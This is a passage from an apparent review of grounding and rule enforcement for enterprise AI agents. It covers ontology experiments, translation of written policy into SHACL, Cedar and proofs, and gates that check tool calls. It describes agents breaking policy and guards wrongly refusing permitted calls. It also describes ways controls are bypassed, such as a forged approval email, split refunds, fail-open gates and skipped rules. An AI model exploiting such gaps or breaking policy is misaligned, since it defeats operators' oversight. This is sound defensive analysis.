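The scores covered four measures. Terminological fidelity is the share of industry terms in the answer that match the ontology's definitions. Metric accuracy is the share of business figures that fall within the ontology's ranges, and regulatory compliance is the share of cited regulations that the ontology lists. Role consistency is how well the answer fits the job's decision-making, key figures and style.

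Compared with no grounding, the ontology produced statistically significant improvements in metric accuracy and role consistency for all three models. Claude's metric accuracy doubled from 0.37 to 0.74, and its role consistency rose by 0.27. Tuan and Sanyal report effect sizes for Claude of 0.460 for metric accuracy and 0.614 for role consistency, using Kendall's W. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the four conditions rank across tasks, not how much the scores improved. Terminological fidelity did not improve significantly for any model, and regulatory compliance improved significantly only for Qwen.

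The comparison with text went less well for the ontology. These are Claude's average scores:

| Industry | Ungrounded | Text | Ontology | Ontology and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
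| All | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Text had the highest overall average and scored 17 points above the ontology in fintech and 11 in healthcare, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant on any of the four measures. The experiment had too few tasks to reliably detect a moderate difference in either direction, so it does not prove that text is better. It also provides no evidence that the ontology's structure improved the answers.

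The ontology condition averaged three points higher with the quality judge than without it. If the judge only rated and flagged finished answers, it did not change them, and the difference is due to chance. The two conditions scored 0.42 and 0.89 on one task about a card-security standard, which suggests that chance can change individual scores substantially.

### Familiar terms and unfamiliar rules

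Tuan and Sanyal list the tasks on which the ontology helped or hurt most. Five of them show how uneven the effect was:

| Task | Ungrounded | Text | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover in a buy-now-pay-later business | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Time taken to underwrite a policy | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Levels of PCI DSS, the card-security standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Combined ratio (an insurer's claims and costs relative to premiums) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
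| Persistency (how many customers keep their policies) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The first two tasks depend on a company's own targets and procedures, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The other three concern public standards and textbook terms. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that on familiar topics the added definitions displace what the model already knows, but their own text condition makes this doubtful. Its eight paragraphs also took up space in the prompt, yet with them the model did better on the two insurance terms and still scored perfectly on PCI DSS. The length, format or selection of the ontology prompt seems a more likely cause. Tuan and Sanyal also acknowledge that the added context may have influenced the model that scored the answers.

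They call their broader finding the inverse parametric knowledge effect, meaning that the ontology helps more when the model has learned less about a field in training. The ontology raised Claude's average by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with 0.12 across the English-language industries. Qwen and Gemma also gained more in the Vietnamese industries than in the English-language ones. Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen gained 0.22, Gemma 0.20 and Claude 0.15, though Claude's gain is 0.19 when calculated from the industry averages above.

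Part of this is because Claude had more room to improve in the Vietnamese industries, where it started from about 0.46, compared with about 0.67 in the others. But the ontology also closed more of the gap to a perfect score in the Vietnamese industries (a little over half) than in healthcare (just under half) or in fintech and insurance (roughly 30%).

The pattern that Tuan and Sanyal describe is much weaker when the model reads paragraphs of text, which raises a bigger doubt. Text improved Claude's score by 0.30 in Vietnamese banking and 0.27 in Vietnamese insurance, but also by 0.28 in fintech and 0.29 in healthcare. Only English-language insurance gained little. The ontology may have looked especially useful in Vietnam partly because it did worse than text in fintech and healthcare.

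Tuan and Sanyal's recommendation based on this effect, to add only what the model probably doesn't know, is still sensible. A retailer gains much more from stating its own 500-euro limit, which no model could have learned from public data, than from explaining what a refund is. Newer models will probably need less help with public regulations than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but they will need just as much with a company's private rules.

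### The case for structured definitions

Tuan and Sanyal accept that text and ontology achieved comparable scores, but give three reasons to prefer an ontology. They argue that it can express relations such as approval chains, which flat documents cannot. They add that a company can change one part of an ontology without rewriting the rest, and that software can check structured definitions but not paragraphs.

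The first reason is overstated, because a sentence such as "a manager approves any refund above 500 euros" can express an approval rule. The third reason is the strongest, because ordinary software cannot reliably apply that sentence, but it can look up a structured limit and compare it with the amount in a tool call or a reply.

But Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that FAOS had no such check on the model's answers. They only propose a validator, so the main advantage they claim for structured definitions did not affect the results.

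The proposed validator would also need changes before a company could rely on it. Among other conditions, it requires every figure in an answer to fall within the range defined in the ontology. If those ranges describe a healthy company, the validator would reject a correct report that an insurer is losing money. A second proposal uses OWL and accepts an answer unless the ontology contradicts it. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a fact isn't false just because it is missing, so this check would accept an agent's false claim that a manager had approved the 800-euro refund.

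Even with a working validator, a company would still have to decide what the model should read. It could keep structured rules for its software to check and give the model well-written paragraphs about the same rules. FAOS already turns its definitions into ordinary language for the prompt. Judging by this experiment, the agent would perform no worse with prose.

Tuan and Sanyal also argue that their text condition was unusually strong, because the paragraphs came from the ontology's own source documents. They expect the ontology to have a larger advantage over the messy files that most companies have, and cite the 55% improvement in fact recall reported in the OG-RAG paper. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. A company that has built an ontology also has the material for good paragraphs, so the relevant comparison for that company is with well-organised text.

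### Problems with the design

Tuan had a financial interest in the result because he founded the company that develops FAOS. He also built the ontology and the software for the experiment. To their credit, Tuan and Sanyal report results that do not favour the product, including the higher average for text.

The scoring is a larger problem. The reference answers came from the same documents as the ontology, so the agent was given some of the material it was scored against. The scores therefore do little to show whether its answers were right by any outside standard. If the ontology contained an outdated regulation, an agent would score well for repeating it and lose marks for citing the current one. The text condition had the same advantage, so comparing text with ontology is fairer than comparing either with no grounding.

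Tuan later used a scoring rule that is an extreme case of this problem. He trained a small model to use the FAOS ontology and compared it with GPT-5 on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks. An answer passed if it mentioned at least one of the task's ontology terms, which came from definitions both models had just read. Each model passed 36 tasks. Tuan acknowledges that the rule rewards repeating a term even if the model uses it incorrectly.

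In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own answers as well as those of Qwen and Gemma, and no human expert checked the scores. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which model judges agreed with experts on only 64% to 68% of specialist tasks. They estimate that a 35% disagreement rate would reduce the gain in metric accuracy from 0.37 to about 0.24. That estimate accounts for unreliable scoring, but it would not correct for a judge that systematically gives higher scores to answers in the ontology's wording.

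The experiment is also smaller than its number of runs suggests. Regulatory compliance, metric accuracy and role consistency were each measured on only 15 tasks, and terminological fidelity on 20. Repeating a task three times makes its score steadier but adds no new situations. An earlier version with three industries found no significant effect on regulatory compliance (p = 0.072). After Tuan and Sanyal added the two Vietnamese industries, the overall test became significant (p = 0.003). Adding data after seeing a result that narrowly missed significance makes a false positive more likely, although Tuan and Sanyal do not give that result as their reason for adding the industries.

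### Later and outside evidence

The same researchers, Tuan and Sanyal, ran the closest thing to a second test in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). They asked models to write test scenarios for agents in the same five industries, then counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered. With Claude, the structured ontology led to 48.3% coverage, 3.7 points more than text chunks from the ontology, a difference far from statistically significant. In Vietnamese banking, where the earlier results suggest a strong case for an ontology, the text chunks led to 57% coverage and the ontology to 49%. The ontology was at a disadvantage because Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30% of its regulatory constraints to make the test less circular.

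The scenarios written with the ontology were significantly more specific to their industry, scoring 4.77 out of 5 compared with 4.62 for those written with text. But Tuan and Sanyal had decided in advance that only a difference of a full point would matter in practice. They call their safeguard against circularity a "pseudo-control" because the same person designed the ontology and the checklist of requirements.

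This follow-up gives only weak support to the inverse knowledge effect. Compared with a plain prompt, the ontology raised coverage by 12.0 points for Qwen, 7.7 for Claude and 3.7 for Gemma. Gemma, the smaller of the two open models, gained the least. Tuan and Sanyal describe the pattern as exploratory and partly tautological, because they used each model's score without the ontology both to measure its knowledge and to calculate its gain.

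No independent group appears to have repeated the FAOS experiment. *Generative Ontology Induction* (2026) reports that a model with a full job-description ontology in its prompt filled in all 23 applicable items. The comparison was with a generic three-field template, so the result shows that a model can follow a detailed list, but not whether the list needs to be an ontology. The test by Pan and colleagues is more informative about where an ontology is useful. Putting the ontology in the prompt helped, but having software also use it to check the model's plans and build the queries helped more.

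## Turning written policy into machine-checkable rules

Software can check an agent's actions only against rules written in a formal language, but most companies keep their rules in handbooks and manuals, so somebody has to translate them. Language models can now do much of this work, but their mistakes are easy to overlook because a mistranslated rule often runs without an error message.

### From a sentence to a constraint

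The first step is to find the sentences that set a rule, such as "A manager must approve any refund above 500 euros", and set aside general goals such as "We want every customer to be happy". The next step is to classify each rule as an obligation (like the refund rule), a permission or a prohibition.

The third step states the rule in logic. Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic: O for what is obligatory, P for what is permitted and F for what is forbidden. The approval rule becomes:

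```
for every r:
  if Refund(r) and amount(r) > 500
  then O( there is some m with Manager(m) and approvedBy(r, m) )
```

A model might have written `hasManagerApproval` instead of `approvedBy`. The fourth step therefore replaces the rule's words with the names that the company's ontology uses. The last step produces a constraint, such as this SHACL shape:

```
ex:RefundApproval a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
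  sh:property [ sh:path ex:amount ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:or (
    [ sh:path ex:amount ; sh:maxInclusive 500 ]
    [ sh:path ex:approvedBy ;
      sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:class ex:Manager ] ;
      sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ]
  ) .
```

The shape requires every refund to have exactly one amount, and any refund over 500 to have at least one `approvedBy` link to a manager. Without the first requirement, a refund with no recorded amount would pass, because there would be no value to check against the limit.

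Here is the result for the 800-euro refund, before and after a manager approves it:

```
refund77       type         Refund
refund77       amount       800
                            → does not conform: refund77 fails sh:or

added:
refund77       approvedBy   claireMartin
claireMartin   type         Manager
                            → conforms
```

If the data did not list Claire Martin as a manager, the refund would still fail.

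### PolicyKG and a university's rules

Kaewsawee and colleagues built PolicyKG, which carries out these steps on policy documents. They tested it on 81 pages (1,663 sentences) of policies from the Asian Institute of Technology. A filter picked out sentences with words such as "must" and "may", and Mistral 7B, a small open model, identified 443 rules among them.

The model's classification matched the human labels for 86.9% of the rules. A program that always answered "obligation" would have scored 69.5%, the share of rules that were obligations. The model did worst on permissions, labelling 22 of the 75 as obligations. A simple statistical classifier trained on the university's own labelled rules scored 90.3%, but the language model needs no labelled rules, which few companies have.

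The system turned 351 of the 443 rules (79.2%) into valid logical formulas, and fixed templates then turned the formulas into shapes. Most of the other 92 rules came from long sentences, often with several conditions or a bulleted list. Kaewsawee and colleagues found no rule that needed more than first-order logic, so the difficulty was in how the sentences were written. For these 92 rules, the model wrote SHACL directly, and 42 of the resulting shapes were invalid. The project's compliance dashboard skips invalid shapes, so nearly one rule in ten would go unchecked.

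The test of the shapes' behaviour covered only the 69 that had examples of data that should pass or fail. The F1 score was 0.866, with a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.778, so the errors were mostly misses rather than false alarms. The same project produced the ontology, the shapes and the reference answers, so the score is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

A valid shape can also omit part of its rule. One of the paper's examples translates "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" into a shape that requires at least one `payFee` link. The shape omits "before each semester", so a student who paid once, two years ago, could pass the check.

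The choice of names matters as much as the logic. An obligation's shape with the wrong property name flags every case, as with the approvals recorded under `signedOffBy`. A prohibition's shape with the same mistake never flags anything, because it allows zero such links and finds zero. Kaewsawee and colleagues tested a fixed vocabulary on 15 rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Without the vocabulary, the model invented names such as `transfersData`, and only 1 of the 15 properties matched the target ontology exactly, compared with 11 when the vocabulary was supplied. In a separate comparison, a simpler method that retrieved ten likely names for each rule got 9 right, which is not significantly different from 11. Giving the model a list of names to choose from seems to matter much more than how the list is provided. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which studies how to translate written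 requirements into logic about the order of events, also identifies a vocabulary gap as the main obstacle in driving law.

### Why the classifier failed on leases

The classifier did far worse on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, fell from 0.810 on the university's rules to 0.370. For permissions alone, F1 was 0.038.

The cause was the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", which leases often use to grant a permission. The model treated "shall" as the sign of an obligation. A tenant's right to sublet would become a duty to sublet, and a compliance check would report every tenant who had not sublet. A retailer whose terms say that customers "shall be entitled to" a refund could have the same problem.

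Kaewsawee and colleagues expect that a vocabulary for leases would correct this error. But they apply their fixed vocabulary only in the last stage, after the classifier has labelled the permission as an obligation. A correction would have to affect the classifier, and they have not tested one that does.

### NOMOS and the rules that block themselves

PolicyKG reports violations in data, whereas *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a policy into a gate that blocks an agent's tool calls. Each rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. People prepare a list of conditions for each domain, such as `user_confirmed`, and write the code that tests each one. The language model only matches policy sentences to conditions and tools. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach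 to access rules, with the model filling in a small template and a compiler with fixed rules writing the policy.

The NOMOS compiler works in four passes. It splits the document into clauses, has the model propose rules for them five times, checks the proposals, and writes out the rules that appear in most of the five attempts. On the τ²-bench policies, it reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules for the airline and 53 to 5 for the retailer. Most of the removed proposals were duplicates, but it also found structural defects in 29 of the airline proposals and 7 of the retail ones.

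The retail policy, for example, tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. The compiler found the problem by comparing the tools the rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and removed the two authentication tools from the rule. When Yu and colleagues repeated the process on a fresh set of proposals with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

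These checks cannot detect a rule that works but forbids the wrong thing. A telecom policy in the same benchmark requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced the opposite rule, which forbids sending a payment request while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

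### What the compiled rules changed

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted violations by applying a separate set of hand-written rules to the calls that changed data. Safe completion is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and broke none of the hand-written rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
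| Calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| The same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 35.6% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% |

Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get the customer's explicit "yes". If a customer agrees to two changes at once, the gate applies the "yes" only to the first and requires another for the second. If one "yes" is enough for both, many of the agent's original violations no longer count as violations. The gain in safe completion then disappears for retail but remains for airline.

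The gated airline agent also made far fewer changes to the database, 116 compared with 353. It still completed more tasks, because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong final state, which makes the task fail.

Refusing forbidden calls is useful only if the gate does not also refuse permitted ones. Yu and colleagues took conversations in which the ungated agent had succeeded and listed the calls that the gate would have refused. They then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the policy permitted those calls. It classified 21 of 43 as permitted in the airline part and 36 of 66 in retail. This sample probably overstates the problem, since it contains only successful conversations, and the judging model made many factual mistakes in an earlier audit. In 48 of the 57 disputed cases, the disagreement was about whether one "yes" covers several changes. The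 records supported the gate in six of the other nine.

The last three were real errors. Under the airline policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but passengers can change cabin on the same flights. One tool handles both changes, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for all basic economy bookings. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules would have made in the ungated agent's recorded conversations, including the wrong ones.

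The compiler also missed whole clauses. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two clauses that had no rule. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go, much like the account rule in the refund example, so this gate might well have let the payment to account B through.

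All three researchers work at Corners, a company that has not released the software. They did publish the rules the gate enforced and the hand-written rules they used to count violations, and they reported the basic economy error themselves.

### What a proof covers

Miculicich, Parmar and their team at Google give the language model more freedom. As Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, the model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, together with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatic tests and then uses a program called Nagini to try to prove that the function meets the conditions. For the approval rule, the statement to prove might be:

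```
{ amount ≥ 0 }
check_refund(amount, approved)
{ if amount > 500 and not approved, the result is "deny" }
```

This form is called a Hoare triple. It means that if the first condition holds when the function starts, the last one will hold when it ends. A proof covers every possible amount, not only those somebody thought to test.

But the proof only checks the function against the formal conditions, not against the written policy. If the agent pays 800 euros as two refunds of 400, the function correctly allows both and the proof is still valid, although the retailer may have wanted the 500-euro limit to apply to the whole order. The proof would also succeed if the model had written 5,000 instead of 500 in both the function and the conditions.

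The inputs are another weak point. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's data at run time and fills in values such as `approved`. If the model sets `approved` to true because an email says "my manager has already approved this", the proven function will allow the payment.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the formal conditions by hand. When no user is available, the system picks the interpretation that seems most plausible. *interwhen* (2026) has the same gap, because a language model writes both the specification and the program, and a proof in the language Lean shows only that the two are consistent.

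In its main security test, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A much simpler guardrail, which used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy, also reached zero, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks under it, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The proof step may have contributed little to the security result, because when the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before that step was added. On a test with web agents, between 5% and 9% of VeriGuard's refusals were wrong, depending on the model.

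### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that also translates policies into logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the product extracts rules and a list of variables from a document the customer uploads. A "fidelity report" scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the statements it is based on. The customer reviews, tests and deploys the rules. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the variables, and software checks the result against the rules.

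Unlike VeriGuard and NOMOS, the product checks what a model writes, and it only reports what it finds. If a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the company's own application has to stop the message.

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" describes a best case, so customers cannot predict from this figure how accurate the checks will be on their own documents.

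*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the method that, according to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements. Where correctness matters most, the system translates a statement several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never declares an invalid statement valid, but a system with that soundness could still fail to confirm many valid answers. Nearly all the researchers work at AWS, and no independent test of the product appears to be public.

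AWS warns in its documentation that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the product may return "valid" for his statement.

### Exceptions, conflicts and vague words

Suppose the retailer lets managers accept a return after 30 days if the product was faulty. A shape that contains only the 30-day rule will report every such refund as a violation. PolicyKG records when one rule overrides another and found 12 such cases in the university's policies, but an ordinary SHACL processor doesn't act on these records. The simplest solution is to write the exception into the condition, so that it allows a refund if delivery was within 30 days or a manager accepted a late return of a faulty product. The condition becomes unwieldy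 as exceptions accumulate. Defeasible logic handles exceptions by giving rules priorities, so that a rule applies unless a higher-priority rule overrides it, but a person still has to set the priorities.

Rules can also conflict. One section of a policy might require staff to refund faulty goods on the same day, while another requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros. If a customer returns a faulty 800-euro coat when no manager is at work, the retailer cannot follow both. Software can find some conflicts once the rules are formal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into the logic language Datalog and analyses them for contradictions. According to Yu and colleagues, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an analyser for the policy language Cedar to find rules that conflict or have no effect.

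Finding a conflict doesn't settle which rule should take precedence. If two NOMOS rules require an order to have contradictory statuses before the agent may use a tool, the gate stops applying either rule to that tool. The agent can keep working, but neither rule protects the tool. For a payment tool, it would be safer to block the calls until somebody resolves the conflict.

Vague words are even harder to turn into rules. *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of instructions that are hard to check reliably. AWS likewise warns that automated reasoning does not suit subjective decisions that require human judgement. If a policy allows late returns for a "reasonable" excuse, the retailer can replace the word with something measurable, such as a hospital stay, but this makes the policy stricter. Alternatively, it can leave the decision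 to an employee and have the software check only that the employee made it. The second option keeps the flexibility that "reasonable" was probably meant to provide.

Even sentences that look precise often have more than one meaning. *NeuroSTAR* excludes 48% of the data in existing benchmarks for this kind of translation because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### What human review can catch

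*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that a language model translating policy into rules can leave out a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. A reviewer can find invented rules fairly easily if each rule appears next to its source sentence, as in NOMOS. Finding misstated conditions takes more knowledge. For example, to notice the basic economy error, a reviewer would have to know that the same tool also changes cabins.

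Missing clauses are the easiest errors to overlook because there is no rule to review. To find them, the reviewer has to start from the policy and check which rule enforces each sentence. A coverage report helps by listing the sentences that no rule enforces.

Most people who know a company's refund policy cannot read SHACL or Datalog. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes translating the formal rule back into ordinary language, formalising that text again and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper treats agreement as evidence that the first translation was faithful, though not proof, since a model can misread a sentence the same way twice. The plain-language version is also useful for human review. If the policy requires a manager to approve large refunds but the plain-language version allows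 any employee to approve them, someone who knows the policy can spot the mistake without reading the formal rule.

It also helps to compare each rule with the policy sentence instead of with another person's formal version, because two rule sets can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as the basic economy error shows. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* scores rules this way.

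Concrete cases are probably the best thing to show a reviewer. The retailer could ask its head of customer service whether a refund of exactly 500 euros needs approval, whether two refunds of 400 euros on one order do, and whether a manager may approve a refund to herself. She can answer without knowing formal logic, and some of her answers may not be in the written policy. The retailer can keep the cases and her answers as tests and rerun them whenever the policy or the translating model changes.

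## Checking each proposed action before it runs

Once a company has written its rules in a formal language, software can check every tool call against them before the call runs. This check takes work to build and maintain, so it is worth knowing first how well agents follow a policy stated only in their prompt.

### How far instructions go

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested instructions in simulated business applications with rules such as a 500-dollar transfer limit. One language model wrote the requests, and another, Claude Sonnet 5, acted as the agent. The main test had 1,070 episodes, half built around a violation and half harmless. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as transferring too much money, so hiding forbidden tools would not have prevented any.

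The researchers also tested guards, which are separate language models that read the policy and each proposed call and decide whether to block the call. They trained one guard, based on the small open model Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds of new examples, including violations it had missed and permitted calls it had blocked.

| Set-up | Episodes in which a violation went through | Harmless episodes with a refusal |
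|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard, no special training | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Shang and colleagues built the test from requests that had already led an agent without the policy to make a forbidden call, so a figure near 100% was almost certain. The 98.5% therefore does not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use. The 14.8% is more informative. Even with the policy in its prompt, a capable model carried out about one in seven of these requests, and it refused about one in eleven harmless ones.

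Training the guard reduced the number of violations it let through but doubled its false rejections, which accumulate over a long task. In VIOLA, a collection of recorded runs by teams of agents, runs average about 15 calls, and the trained guard blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 runs that broke no rule.

All four researchers work at AWS, which sells controls for agents. They did not compare their guard with ordinary code that checks the same rules, although they used such code to help label the test cases. They intend the guard for policies that nobody has written as code, and they note that a company with complete checks in code can use those directly. Code can check the retailer's account rule with a single comparison, so a guard that misses 8% of violations would be a poor way to enforce it.

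### From a proposed call to a decision

A gate is a function with three inputs: the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the current state of the company's systems. It returns "allow" or "reject", usually with a reason. For the retailer's delivery and account rules, it could look like this:

```
gate("issue_refund", order, amount, account, state):
    record = state.orders[order]
    if today - record.deliveredOn > 30 days:
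        reject "The refund period for this order has ended."
    if account ≠ record.paidFrom:
        reject "Refunds go only to the account that paid."
    allow
```

When the agent proposes `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=800, account=B)`, the application intercepts the call and passes it to the gate. The gate reads the order's record from the retailer's database, not from the email or anything the agent has written. The call meets the delivery rule because the parcel arrived 12 days ago, but the gate rejects it because the record shows that account A paid, not account B. The refund function never runs, and the model receives the reason for the rejection instead of the function's result.

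The agent can then replan, for example by explaining the rule to the customer or proposing the refund again with account A. The gate checks the new refund call from the beginning, and the call satisfies both rules. The approval rule, which the code above leaves out, would then hold the call until a manager approves it.

The state can change between the check and the payment. If the agent sends the same refund twice in quick succession, both calls might pass a check that the order has no earlier refund, because neither payment is in the database yet. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this by recording each allowed call before the tool runs. A second attempt at a one-time action then fails even while the outcome of the first is unknown.

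### Missing rules and broken gates

A gate also needs a default for calls that no rule covers. Suppose the retailer adds a tool called `issue_store_credit` and nobody writes a rule for it. Under default-allow, the agent can issue 800 euros of credit without a check. Under default-deny, the tool does not work until someone writes a rule that permits it. Default-deny causes more interruptions, but staff notice a blocked tool much sooner than a missing rule.

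A company must also decide what happens when the gate itself fails, for example because the order database does not respond. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) made their gates fail open, letting a call through if the gate's code hits an error, so that bugs would not block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a payment system, anyone who could crash the gate could bypass it. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built fails closed, denying the call if data is missing or malformed. With that design, a database outage would stop all refunds, which is inconvenient but usually easier to fix than wrong payments.

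### Permit and forbid rules in Amazon's AgentCore

Thoughtworks argues that many operational rules belong in a policy engine, which is software that stores rules and evaluates requests against them, and not in an ontology. AWS sells one for agents. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains, the engine attaches to a gateway between agents and their tools, and security staff can change the rules without touching the agent's code. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Two of the retailer's rules might look like this in simplified Cedar:

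```
permit (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.account != context.input.paidFrom };
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool and the resource is the gateway. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the engine allows a call if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, and denies it otherwise. A 300-euro refund to account A would go through. The 800-euro refund would not, because no `permit` rule covers it, so the retailer would need another rule for refunds that a manager has approved.

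Translating a written requirement into a formal rule can introduce errors. On the same page, AWS states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but its Cedar rule tests for an amount below 500, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500.

The account rule above has a more serious problem, because the agent's call contains no `paidFrom` value. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules in AgentCore can use only the caller's identity and the tool's input arguments, so they cannot look up an order. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the rule takes that date from the tool call. If the model writes the wrong date, the rule can allow a refund on an old order. AWS warns in the article that arguments come from the model, unlike details in the caller's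 login token, which the model cannot change.

The company can supply the missing facts with a request interceptor, a function that runs before the policy check. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes using one to add context to a request. The retailer's interceptor could look up order 1042 and add the paying account and the delivery date. It would have to overwrite any values the model had supplied for those fields, so that the agent couldn't fill them in itself.

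According to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any rule that causes an error, which may surprise a buyer. If `paidFrom` is missing, the `forbid` rule above is skipped and a 300-euro refund to account B goes through. One Cloud Please, a cloud-computing blog, describes a similar case, in which a rule against access from outside an administrators' network is skipped because the field it tests is missing. Cedar's designers considered denying every request when a rule causes an error, but feared that adding one faulty rule to a hundred good ones would bring down a working application.

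The retailer can avoid the problem by moving the account test into the `permit` rule. If `paidFrom` is missing, that rule fails and permits nothing, so the engine denies the refund by default. Before deployment, AgentCore also checks rules against a list of the tools and their parameters, which should catch many references to nonexistent fields.

Because Cedar has no loops or stored state, software can analyse a whole set of rules mathematically and show, for instance, that an edit allows more than before. In AWS's example, an author adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies less often, so the rule is looser even though the edit looks stricter, and a discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product, which the old rule blocked, goes through. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so a rule that allows only one refund per order works only if other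 software supplies the history.

A company can also run the rules without enforcing them. AWS lets customers set an individual rule to `LOG_ONLY`, and AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* documents the same setting for a whole gateway, which then logs the result of each check but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find false rejections before launch. If nobody changes the setting afterwards, actions that break the rules will be logged but will still run.

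### Four gates in an airline test

Reddy and colleagues found that gates both protected the company and increased the number of completed tasks in the airline part of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels a booking even when the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, and an operator reading the transcript would have seen nothing unusual.

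The researchers wrote four gates that block wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, cancellations that the policy does not allow, and changes to any record the agent has not read. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with and without the gates, then repeated the GPT-4o mini test with 15 new runs per task.

| Tasks completed | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first test | 29.6% | 42.0% |
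| GPT-4o mini, repeat with new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, no repeat | 61.2% | 71.6% |

As in the NOMOS airline test, the gates raised success by blocking changes that would have made the task fail. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

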